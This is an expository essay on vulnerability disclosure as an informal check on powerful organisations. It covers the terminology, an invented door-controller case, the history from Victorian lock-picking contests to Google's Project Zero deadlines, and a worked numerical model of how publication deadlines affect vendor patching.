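# Vulnerability disclosure and unauthorised security research as a check on powerful technology

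## What vulnerability disclosure is and whom it can constrain

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in technology to the organisation that can fix it and, usually some time later, to the public. The person who finds the flaw often has no connection with that organisation. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) recounts how outsiders, some of them students, found flaws in voting machines, copy-protection schemes, travel cards and bicycle locks, and how some of them faced recriminations or lawsuits for it. The customs for disclosure have roots in a nineteenth-century argument about locks and took roughly their present form in the age of networked software. They matter beyond computing because they seem to give private individuals a power over companies and governments that no law has granted.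 It is an open question how strong that power is and whether it could extend to the companies that build advanced AI.

### The basic terms

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed vulnerability reports between outsiders and companies since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A security policy is a rule about who may do what with a system, such as "only the account holder may read these messages". Because the policy can be implicit, a flaw can count as a vulnerability even if the maker promised nothing in writing. Programming mistakes cause many vulnerabilities, but so do design decisions, careless settings and unforeseen interactions between systems.

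An exploit is a working program or method that uses a vulnerability. It may be harmless and do just enough to prove that the flaw exists. But an exploit that convinces a sceptical engineer may also help a criminal, and much of the argument about disclosure concerns who should have it and when. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, but it protects nobody until the people who run the product install it.

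"Zero-day" has several meanings. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) use it for a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. The CERT Coordination Center's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists other senses in use: a flaw unknown to both the vendor and the public, one that becomes public before the vendor hears of it, and one that becomes public before a fix exists. In each case, defenders do not yet have a patch.

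The finder is whoever discovers the flaw. The vendor is whoever is able to fix it, which may be a large company or a few volunteers who maintain free software. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, passes information between them.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier helps ensure that everyone is talking about the same flaw. The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes it as a unique alphanumeric label for a specific vulnerability. Many vendors assign these labels for their own products, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) the vendor usually gets the first opportunity to do so. The vendor can dispute a flaw but can't prevent a label simply by ignoring it. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses a label, or doesn't answer the request within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if so,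 direct another organisation to assign one. A flaw can get a label even if no patch exists.

### What a finder can do

The finder may stay silent for ordinary reasons, such as being busy or the product being obsolete. The vendor then avoids bad press, while users go on relying on a product whose risk they can't judge. Silence is safe only as long as nobody else finds the flaw, and it is hard to establish how often someone else does. The CERT Coordination Center's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on the outcomes of non-disclosure are scarce because the flaws are by definition out of view.

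Selling is more lucrative. Some buyers are commercial surveillance vendors, companies that supply governments and other clients with tools for breaking into phones and computers. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and for the first time attributed more of them to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. The count covers only the exploitation that somebody detected, and it doesn't reveal how many of the flaws came from an outside finder who sold them. Still, the incentives are clear enough. The buyer's access lasts only while the flaw stays unfixed, so the buyer wants the vendor kept ignorant, and everyone else who uses the product carries the risk. Governments sit on both sides of this trade. The United States has an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide case by case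 whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for offensive use. (A finder can also take money from the vendor itself, through a bug bounty, but that sale ends in a report to the party that can repair the product.)

A finder who tells the vendor privately gives it a head start over attackers, which helps users a great deal, but only if the vendor acts. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues that vendors have an economic reason not to act, because vulnerabilities are largely an externality that harms users much more than the company that caused it. By his account, vendors ignored private reports for years, and some threatened the finders with legal action. Schneier campaigns for publication and is working from memory, not measurements, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on that account being fair.

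Bringing in a coordinator makes most sense when the vendor doesn't answer, several vendors share the same faulty component, or the finder and vendor disagree about whether the flaw is real. CERT/CC can sometimes test the finder's claim independently. But involving a coordinator means more people know about the undisclosed flaw, and each added party and each week of delay makes a leak more likely.

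A finder can also publish the flaw. Partial publication warns users but holds back the technical details that would speed up an attack, while publishing everything at once is called full disclosure. Defenders of full disclosure think that users deserve to know what they have bought and that other researchers need the details to confirm the finding. In *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, a post on the security blog Securosis, Rich (2007) objects that most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves, so they still depend on the vendor for a remedy while attackers now have the information too. Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, held that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had fostered a grey market in exploits, according to smcalearney's (2007) summary in *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list.

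Schneier and Rich are partly counting different people. In Rich's account, the people who lose are the users exposed immediately, while the people who benefit in Schneier's account include users of later products, whose makers have learned to expect publicity. We can't tell from a single case which group is larger.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability reports it privately, waits, and publishes after a fix or on a set date. Many people used to call this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC dropped the phrase because vendors used it to condemn publication without a patch, while finders replied that vendors were irresponsible for patching slowly.

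### One report from start to finish

Suppose that Ruth Beale, a network technician, buys a second-hand door controller made by Norwick, a firm that sells electronic locks to offices, and finds a flaw in it. The example is invented, but the order of events follows the ideal process that the CERT Coordination Center describes for a finder who deals directly with a vendor.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happens |
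|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Discovery | Beale finds that anyone on the same office network can make the controller open a door without a password. |
| 4 March | Reporting | She sends Norwick a description and a short program that demonstrates the flaw, and says that she will publish on 2 June. The embargo begins. |
| 6 March | Reporting | Norwick acknowledges the message. |
| 13 March | Triage | A Norwick engineer reproduces the flaw and ranks it as urgent. |
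| 20 March | Remediation | Norwick expects to have a patch by the end of May and agrees to publish on Beale's date. |
| 11 May | Remediation | Beale tries a draft patch and finds that it fails on older models. Norwick corrects it. |
| 26 May | Remediation | The two exchange draft advisories (public notices describing the flaw and the remedy). Norwick reserves the label CVE-1900-0417. |
| 2 June | Publication | Norwick releases the patch, and both sides publish their advisories. |
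| 3 June | Publication | Norwick publishes the CVE record, a public entry that describes the flaw and names the affected product. |
| June onwards | Deployment | Building managers install the patch, some within days and some never. |

The label begins with 1900 because the CVE Program reserves that prefix for examples. Under the program's rules, an organisation that makes a label public has 72 hours to publish the record.

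Until 2 June, an intruder who found the flaw independently would have met no defence, and the building managers would not have known they needed one. After publication on that date, any intruder can read about the flaw, and only buildings with the patch are safe. The others can remain at risk for years, because somebody may have to update equipment like door controllers by hand.

The arrangement was most fragile at the reply of 20 March, when Norwick could have stopped answering. Beale could then have gone to a coordinator or published alone, which CERT/CC regards as common and acceptable when a vendor stops responding, though it recommends sending the vendor a draft first. Evidence that burglars were already using the flaw would have been a strong reason to publish earlier. In this story, no contract or regulator holds Norwick to 2 June, only Beale's statement that she will publish.

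### Testing with and without permission

Beale worked on a controller she owned, so if she broke it, she would lose only that controller. CERT/CC distinguishes a product (every controller of that model) from an instance (one controller in one place). By taking apart her own instance, Beale learned something about the whole product. She didn't ask Norwick for permission, and in practice she didn't need to.

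Trying the same trick on a bank's doors would have been different, because it would have meant testing someone else's live system without permission. Such a test can interrupt a service, leave a door open or expose strangers' records, and the people at risk never agreed to it. It can also find problems that bench work can't, because a careless setting can make one installation vulnerable even when the product is sound. Outsiders can't buy a copy of a service that runs only on the provider's computers, such as web mail or a hosted chatbot. All their testing therefore touches the live system, though a careful tester can keep to their own accounts.

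An invitation gives outside researchers permission to test a system, but it may come with limits on publication. Many organisations publish rules under which outsiders may test their systems and report what they find, often through a company such as HackerOne that hosts these programmes. Under HackerOne's "Standard" terms, the organisation and the researcher coordinate publication once a report is fixed or closed. Under "Limited" terms, the organisation can add conditions if HackerOne approves them, and an organisation with an "Undeclared" programme doesn't claim to follow a standard process. An invited tester can therefore end up with less say over publication than Beale had. Governments also accept reports about their own systems, and the US standards agency NIST recommends how federal bodies should accept and manage them in SP 800-216.

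Beale's bench work and the test at the bank are both unauthorised, meaning that the organisation concerned never agreed to them. That doesn't by itself make a test illegal, which depends on the country, the statute and what the tester did. Schneier describes two disputes from 2008 over flaws in transit cards. A Dutch court let researchers publish their work on an NXP chip, reasoning that any damage came from selling a flawed chip and not from the article about it. In Boston, a court stopped students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from presenting similar findings at a conference, and reversed itself too late for the talk to go ahead. Both rulings concerned publication, so neither shows that the testing was lawful. They do show that a court can reject an organisation's objection to publication, and that an order blocking disclosure can stop a planned talk even if it is later reversed.

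### The informal check

Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools*, an essay by the security researcher Eireann Leverett, makes the most direct case that outsiders with no formal power can constrain a powerful organisation by showing in public that its assurances are false. Leverett borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can disprove it. Similarly, a company that calls its product unbreakable is making a claim about every possible attack, so an outsider needs only one working attack to disprove it. Leverett calls such demonstrations counter-proofs and describes ethical hackers as "an emergent form of regulation" for companies and governments.

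The logic is sound but limited, because a maker that promises little gives outsiders less to disprove, and "we take reasonable care" is harder to refute than "unbreakable". One flaw is little evidence of how safe a product is overall, and a product with a long record of repairs may be safer than one that nobody has examined. Leverett, for example, prefers companies with a history of fixes to companies that report no problems. What counts as a flaw also depends partly on the maker's claims. Under the CVE Program's rules, a physical attack on a device should not normally count as a vulnerability unless a specific security feature, supported claim or policy defends against it.

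A counter-proof also has no effect by itself. Customers, voters or journalists have to hear of it and believe it, and the organisation has to care what they think. Schneier emphasises publicity, which turns a problem for users into a problem for the vendor. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *"Faux" Disclosure*, corrects him by arguing that vendors respond to the threat of full disclosure and to the effect that it would have on their customers. If that is right, a finder has the most influence before publication, while she can still withhold the details.

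The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a formal overseer, also tests companies against their promises. Its *Privacy and Security Enforcement* describes cases against firms that misled consumers by failing to keep sensitive information secure. But the FTC acts under a statute that bars unfair and deceptive practices, and it can take a company to court, whereas Beale can't make Norwick produce any documents.

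Auditors usually see more of the inside than either, because the organisation or the law lets them in, and they judge what they see against an agreed standard. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European rules for auditing AI, argues that researchers and civil-society groups should also conduct audits, as watchdogs against "audit washing and false assurances", and that they can question the standards themselves. A court can order a remedy, but only after someone brings a case, and its orders can be directed at the person who found the flaw, as happened to the Boston students.

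Outside researchers choose their own targets and need neither a complaint nor an agreed standard to begin. They may therefore find what an auditor's checklist omits, but this freedom is also the main reason to doubt that they can replace formal oversight. They can't be ordered to examine a particular product, and no one is accountable for the products they never examine.

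## How the disclosure norms formed, 1851 to 2014

### Locks and ciphers

For decades before 1851, the London locksmiths Bramah & Co. displayed a lock in their Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American representing the lockmakers Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition, won the money. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, gives his time as fifty-one hours. Hobbs had already picked the other famous British lock, Chubb's "detector". According to *Bramah’s ‘Challenge Lock’*, a history on an antiques website, he warned Chubb on 21 July and unlocked a vault door in Westminster the next day in 25 minutes.

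Chubb disputed that the test was fair. Bramah's side later pointed out that the lock in the window was forty years old and had iron parts where newer ones had steel. Software vendors still raise objections like these, and they are sometimes right.

Hobbs sold competing locks, and the contests were partly advertising. As Churchill explains, buyers can't tell before purchase whether a lock will resist a burglar, so makers used public contests to show that theirs would, and rivals had a strong incentive to try hard. When Chubb's foreman, John Goater, picked one of Hobbs's locks in 1854, Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model with a flaw he had already made public and corrected. Another maker, Parnell, insisted that someone had tampered with the lock Goater had opened, and won a libel case against him.

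The affair also raised the question of whether such weaknesses should be discussed openly. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd argued that they should. Burglars already knew a good deal about picking locks and would be the first to use a new method, they wrote, so secrecy mostly kept honest owners ignorant. The treatise compares this to newspaper reports on watered-down milk, which made customers look more carefully without teaching the milkmen anything. Hobbs and Dodd also argued that open discussion would push inventors towards better locks.

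The claim about burglars was an assumption, and Churchill finds that the contests did less to improve locks than makers and observers had hoped. The argument also had an interested party behind it. Later writers usually credit it to Hobbs, but George Dodd compiled the book, Charles Tomlinson revised it, and Hobbs corrected the proofs. He therefore had a hand in the case for exposing his competitors' products. (The publisher did invite Bramah and Chubb to describe their improvements, and printed their replies in full.)

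Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, gave designers a stricter rule in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). He wrote that a military cipher must not depend on keeping its system secret, and that the enemy should be able to capture the system without causing harm. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users must be able to change it at will. An army can replace a stolen key more easily than a method that all its officers have learned.

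Kerckhoffs's principle is about design and doesn't settle what an outsider should do with a flaw. It does weaken one objection to publishing, because a system that can be broken using only a description of it was already weak. That doesn't help people who have to keep using the system until somebody repairs it.

### CERT/CC and Bugtraq

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It infected several thousand computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by a security company, records that the worm relied on weak passwords and several flaws that were already known. But nobody had the job of warning every site that ran the software. Before the end of the year DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set up CERT/CC to coordinate the response to such emergencies.

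CERT/CC also became a clearing house for reports of flaws. It checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. This rule protected users from attackers who would have learned of a flaw by reading about it, but Schneier (2001), in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, argues that it also let vendors neglect private reports. A vendor could avoid the embarrassment of publication for as long as it delayed the fix.

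Other people were already trading flaws privately. Zardoz, an invitation-only mailing list that began in 1989, circulated them among security professionals, though Duo notes that cautious members only hinted at what they had found because an attacker might be reading. Bugtraq, a public list, opened in 1993. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure* includes corrections from readers. One reader says there that Bugtraq was a response to CERT/CC's poor performance and that it ended much of the secret trading because posting was so easy.

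The change took time. In a December 1994 discussion reproduced on the blog flyingpenguin, one contributor declined to post the details of a flaw, said that CERT/CC had them, and asked readers for patience while fixed code reached "far off corners of the world". Farmer and Venema had meanwhile announced SATAN, a free program that let administrators scan their own machines for known weaknesses. According to the blog, SATAN did more to push vendors to act than any single publication, because every customer could now produce a list of problems and ask the vendor about it. L0pht Heavy Industries, a hacker group in Boston, published its own findings and password-cracking tools in the same decade. One of its members later said the group had revived the debate in the 1990s. The blog's author thinks the group joined a debate already under way, and the earlier dates support his view.

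Bugtraq served both users who could act on technical detail and the people who posted it. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, observes that hackers and security firms had a reason to publicise what they found because public recognition advertised their skill. Finders often included working demonstration code, which others turned into tools that people could run without understanding the flaw.

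### Five days to answer an email

Vendors complained about surprise publication, and some appealed to an unwritten rule about how much notice they deserved. In June 2000 a hacker who used the name rain forest puppy (2000) posted *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* to Bugtraq, giving these complaints as the reason for writing a rule down. The hacker promised to follow the policy but didn't try to impose it on anyone else. That October, rain forest puppy (2000) put out a second version, *RFPolicy v2.0*, and described it as looser about time and stricter about communication.

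*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, which survives in a copy held by the learning-software project ILIAS, gives a vendor five working days to answer the finder's first email, not to fix the flaw. Working days are counted by the finder's calendar, and an automatic reply doesn't count as an answer. After that, the vendor owes the finder a progress report at least every five working days. As long as the reports arrive, the finder should help reproduce the problem and allow whatever time the repair reasonably needs. If they stop, the finder may publish. To vendors who want longer, the author replies that without the policy they have no guaranteed time at all.

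A finder wrote this rule, with comments from more than 400 people, and its terms reflect a finder's interests. The vendor must keep the finder informed without being asked, and should credit the finder publicly. If the vendor releases a patch or a warning, the finder may publish everything about the flaw, on the grounds that a partial warning only sends other people looking for it. But the author strongly discourages payment, because it could look like extortion, and suggests free product licences instead.

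The policy dealt with vendors that ignored reports, but it did much less about vendors that replied politely and then did nothing, because the only limit on their delay was the finder's judgement of what was reasonable.

### Culp against Schneier

Several worms spread in 2001, and Code Red alone compromised more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to figures that Duo repeats. In October Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed the security community for helping the people who wrote the worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) named five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) and said that each used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some used the same file names and code as those instructions.

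Culp used the term "information anarchy" for publishing instructions for exploiting security flaws without regard to how people would use them. Defenders of the practice said that it informed administrators, prompted them to act and put pressure on vendors. Culp rejected all three arguments. He said that administrators need to know how to install a patch or change a setting, but don't need to know how an attack works, just as someone taking an aspirin doesn't need to know how to cause a headache. He also said that publication had not prompted people to act, since some patches had been available for as much as a year before the worms and few users had installed them. Finally, he argued that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to find "other ways to protect their customers".

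Culp recommended that anyone who finds a vulnerability tell the vendor, work with it until the patch is complete, and then publish which products are affected, what an attacker could do and how to prevent it. The exploit itself would stay private. Culp expected worms to continue under this rule, but thought novices would find them harder to build.

Schneier, then chief technology officer of the security company Counterpane, answered in November. He described a graph of the danger from a single flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when someone writes a tool that automates the attack, because people with no skill can then carry it out. It falls when the patch appears but never reaches zero, since many machines go unpatched. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Supporters of secrecy try to shrink this area by limiting how many people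 know about the flaw, while supporters of disclosure try to shrink it by making the vendor release a patch sooner.

Schneier argued that researchers should publish details because vendors can deny a flaw that is described vaguely, and can call it theoretical if the description is scientific but has no code. He cited Niels Ferguson, who found a weakness in an Intel system for protecting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the attack as theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, so potential buyers could only choose whom to believe. Schneier also argued that demonstration code is the only way to verify that a patch works.

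Schneier and Culp disagreed less than the phrase "information anarchy" suggests. Schneier wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice, thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools, and opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. They still disagreed about whether publication should wait for the patch, as Culp wanted, or happen on an announced date whether or not a patch was ready, and about whether it should include demonstration code.

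Culp was right that published code could help attackers. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database software at a conference, and the following January the Slammer worm infected 75,000 victims within minutes. Duo reports that Litchfield later realised his code might have served as the worm's template and began to doubt the value of publishing sample code. Culp's point about uninstalled patches also holds up. Shepherd accepts it as evidence that exploit code doesn't get administrators to patch, though he notes that some do use such code to find vulnerable machines or test a fix.

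It is harder to say how many attacks Culp's rule would have prevented. Matching file names show where a worm's author got the material, but not that the author would have failed without it. Anyone can also work out what a patch changed by comparing the old program with the new one. Withholding the exploit therefore slows attackers down, and how much that helps depends on how fast users install the patch. Later events also count against Culp's warning about vendors, since Microsoft still published security advisories and in 2010 wrote them into its disclosure policy.

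Schneier predicted that a return to secrecy would bring back denial and inaction, but there is some evidence that these had never gone away. In *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen started from 36,191 entries in a public archive of exploits and read the 4,867 whose text mentioned disclosure or contact. They concluded that vendors remained reluctant to deal with finders through the 2000s and into the early 2010s. The data probably overstate how often vendors behaved badly, because they come from finders' own logs and only cover cases where the finder published an exploit, but they are enough to show that the problem persisted.

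This supports Schneier's low opinion of vendors, but it counts against his more optimistic claim that full disclosure had already made the industry fix flaws "as quickly as possible". He had no measurements to support that claim or his judgement that publication helped much more than it hurt. In 2000, Microsoft introduced optional automatic updates in Windows, which eventually helped with the part of the problem that worried Culp most.

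### An attempt at a standard

In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit that created the CVE list, and Chris Wysopal of the security consultancy @stake submitted a draft code to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Wysopal had been a member of L0pht. The draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), proposed obligations for researchers and, in return, for vendors. In a mailing-list post, *it's all about timing*, Christey (2002) acknowledged that much of the draft came from RFPolicy but said that the older document focused on the researcher.

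| Step | RFPolicy v2.0 (2000) | The 2002 draft |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 5 working days | 7 calendar days |
| Progress reports | At least every 5 working days | Every 7 days, unless the parties agree on fewer |
| Repair | Reasonable time while the vendor keeps in touch | The vendor should try to finish within 30 days, or must explain why it can't |
| If the vendor is silent or disagrees | After 5 working days of silence, the finder may publish | The finder should bring in a coordinator |
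| Details after the patch | The finder may publish everything | The vendor may ask the finder to hold back details for up to 30 days |

The draft switched to calendar days because working weeks and holidays differ between countries. It also required vendors to accept reports from people who weren't their customers, and recommended that they look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product. Vendors gained the extra month after the patch, and a finder who kept to the process was entitled to credit. Coordinators gained a larger role, since disputes would go to them before the public heard anything. Wysopal's employer sold security advice and Christey's ran the catalogue that recorded published flaws, so both had something to gain from an orderly process.

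Christey and Wysopal withdrew their draft because the IETF dealt with technical protocols, not how people should behave. The draft formally expired on 10 October 2002. Its 30-day period was therefore never binding, but the idea that vendors also had duties recurred in later policies.

Meanwhile, some organisations were earning money from the waiting period. Internet Security Systems, which had been criticised for how it handled several flaws in 2002, adopted a policy of telling paying subscribers about a flaw one day after it told the vendor. Shepherd asked what would stop an attacker from subscribing. Schneier wrote in 2001 that CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days before publication but informed paid subscribers immediately. In both cases, subscribers could protect themselves before other users were told about the flaw.

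Finders were still expected to work for credit rather than money. At the CanSecWest conference in 2009, Alex Sotirov, Dino Dai Zovi and Charlie Miller announced "No More Free Bugs". According to Duo's summary, they argued that finding flaws took days or weeks, that reporting them carried risks, and that vendors were getting valuable work for nothing. Miller had previously sold one flaw for $50,000. The slogan served the interests of researchers with scarce skills and contradicted RFPolicy's advice against payment. The bounty programmes that spread in the following years partly met the demand for payment.

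### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published a serious flaw in Windows XP, with demonstration code, four days after telling Microsoft. CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*, a trade magazine article, describes the criticism he drew from Microsoft and many security specialists. Microsoft argued that the vendor best understood the cause of a flaw and asked researchers to practise "responsible disclosure". It released a patch in July. Ormandy's defenders could rightly say that publicity had worked, and his critics that users had spent weeks exposed to an attack anyone could copy. The case doesn't show how long the repair would have taken if the flaw had stayed private.

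On 20 July, Ormandy and six other Google employees replied to the wider argument in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010). Like CERT/CC, they objected to the word "responsible". They added that vendors were using the principle to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely deployed software, and a much shorter deadline if attackers already knew of the flaw. If the vendor missed the deadline, the researcher would publish an analysis and any workaround.

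The 60-day limit closed the gap in RFPolicy, which had let vendors gain unlimited time just by staying in touch. In a later clarification, the Google team argued that after 60 days users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it, even without a patch, and said the limit wasn't a punishment. They also invited others to hold Google to the same standard. The standard suited Google because much of its software ran on its own servers or, like the Chrome browser, updated itself, whereas Microsoft had to repair and test many versions of Windows on other people's machines.

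That July, Microsoft responded by adopting a new name, "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". According to Duo, this was largely "responsible disclosure" without the loaded adjective. If a vendor didn't respond, the policy allowed an advisory with limited details. The change mattered to researchers because Microsoft no longer implied that everyone else was irresponsible, but the company accepted no fixed deadline for disclosure. The new name eventually became the usual term, though it covers policies both with and without deadlines.

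International standards followed. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) describes how a vendor should handle a report internally: investigate it, decide how urgent it is and produce a remedy. ISO/IEC 29147 (2014), which Duo says Microsoft worked on, covers how the vendor deals with outsiders, including how to receive reports and announce fixes. The standards gave inexperienced vendors a procedure to copy, and customers could ask vendors to follow them. But both are voluntary and neither sets a deadline after which a finder may publish, so they did not settle the main disagreement of 2010.

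Google took the other route in July 2014 by launching Project Zero, a team that would look full-time for unknown flaws in any company's software and publish them on a 90-day deadline. Security firms such as IBM's X-Force had run similar small teams before. Unlike rain forest puppy, Project Zero's researchers had salaries, so they could spend months on one product without having to sell what they found. Google also competed with many of the companies they examined, and a vendor that disliked the deadline would have to threaten Google rather than a lone hacker.

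## How a publication deadline moves a vendor

Project Zero can't fine a vendor or order it to repair anything, so its deadline works, when it does, by making delay more damaging to the vendor. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. Their model helps explain why a deadline can be too short as well as too long.

### The vendor's choice

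In the model, a planner representing CERT/CC or another body that acts in the public interest decides how long a flaw stays secret after the vendor hears of it. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching fast is expensive because the vendor must pull engineers off other work and test in a hurry. A delay gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw but, as Schneier argued, most of the resulting harm falls on users. The vendor therefore tends to patch later than would be best for society as a whole.

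Publishing a vulnerability increases the harm it causes, including the part that falls on the vendor. A planner who shortens the period of secrecy therefore makes the vendor lose more by delaying a patch.

This example of the mechanism uses invented figures and leaves out much of what the paper models. Suppose patching in *t* days costs the vendor 360,000/*t*, so a patch in 90 days costs 4,000 and one in 30 days costs 12,000. Users lose 100 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may have found it, and 2,500 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears 10% of users' losses, and the patch ends all losses immediately.

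With no deadline, the vendor's own cost is 360,000/*t* + 10*t*. It delays the patch until another day would save no more in patching costs than it would add to its own losses, which happens when 360,000/*t*² = 10, or at about day 190. If the vendor bore all the losses, the condition would be 360,000/*t*² = 100, and it would patch on day 60 without a deadline. A well-chosen deadline therefore partly substitutes for legal liability.

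Once the flaw is public, the vendor loses 250 a day, and the same calculation gives a fix at about day 38. So the vendor will hurry to meet a deadline of 60 or 90 days, but it will miss any deadline shorter than 38 days.

| Deadline | Vendor patches | Patching cost | Users' losses (including the vendor's 10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About day 190 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 20,900 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 13,000 |
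| 60 days | Day 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 30 days | About day 38 | 9,500 | 22,900 | 32,400 |

Under the 30-day deadline, the vendor chooses to be eight days late because the delay saves it about 2,500 in patching costs and adds only about 2,000 to its share of the losses. Users lose nearly 20,000 in those eight days. A deadline 30 days longer than the best one costs an extra 1,000, compared with an extra 20,000 for one 30 days shorter, so a finder who doesn't know how fast a vendor can work has good reason to err on the long side.

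This all assumes the vendor believes the threat. Suppose it has no patch as day 90 approaches but promises one on day 95. The harm to users would be 500 if the finder waits and 12,500 if the finder publishes on time, so a finder who cares about users will want to wait. A vendor that expects this will treat day 90 as optional. The finder can avoid this by applying the same rule every time, which is easier for a team with a long run of reports and a reputation to protect than for someone like Ruth Beale, who has one door controller.

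### What changes the best deadline

Faster rediscovery makes secrecy more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to know about the flaw during the embargo. There are signs that rediscovery is speeding up. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023, though a larger number of reports overall would also raise that figure. In the example, faster rediscovery raises users' losses during the secret period, say from 100 a day to 400. Cheaper patching, perhaps because AI systems help write and test the fix, lowers the other cost, say from 360,000/*t* to 90,000/*t*.

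| Case | Best deadline | Total at the best deadline | Total at 30 days | Total at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 days | 12,000 | 32,400 | 13,000 |
| Faster rediscovery | 38 days | 24,700 | 41,400 | 40,000 |
| Cheaper patching | 30 days | 6,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 19 days | 12,300 | 15,000 | 20,900 |

If only rediscovery gets faster, a patch on day 30 would be best for everyone together, but the vendor still won't deliver one before day 38, and a 30-day deadline does slightly worse than a 90-day one. With cheaper patching, the vendor meets the 30-day deadline willingly. The danger of secrecy is therefore a reason to want faster patches, but it doesn't justify a very short deadline unless vendors can also patch faster at a cost they will accept.

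The example leaves out patch quality and what users can do for themselves. Arora, Telang and Xu added both, and found that a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the planner can publish sooner if some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off a feature.

### Whether vendors respond

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to measure how publishing a flaw affects patching. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, a 2% daily chance before publication would become almost 5% afterward. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects patched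 faster than closed-source vendors.

This is good evidence that publicity makes vendors act faster. It is weaker evidence that deadlines do, because a deadline is supposed to work before anything is published. The data are also observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their repair. The data also predate most of today's automatic updating.

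Project Zero's changes to its own rules come closer to testing the threat of publication. At first the team published a flaw once the vendor fixed it, or after 90 days if the vendor hadn't. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial, begun in January 2020, in which the team waited the full 90 days by default, even if the fix came early. A vendor that patched on day 20 would give its users 70 days to install the patch before the details appeared. Other teams soon followed, including Facebook's that September, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

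Project Zero hoped vendors would patch sooner to gain that time, but its manager, Tim Willis, saw no significant shift, according to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*. This may be because the extra safety benefited users, and in the model a vendor that bears a tenth of its users' losses has only a tenth of their incentive to prevent them.

In 2021 Google Project Zero therefore separated the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. Under its "90+30" rule, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and Project Zero published the details 30 days after the release. A patch on day 83, for example, meant publication on day 113. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published at once, unless the vendor asked for an extension of up to 14 days and could finish the patch in that time. For a flaw that attackers were already using, the deadline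 was seven days and the maximum extension was three. Willis said at the time that going straight to 60+30 would be too abrupt, and that the team wanted to start with a deadline most vendors could meet and lower it gradually.

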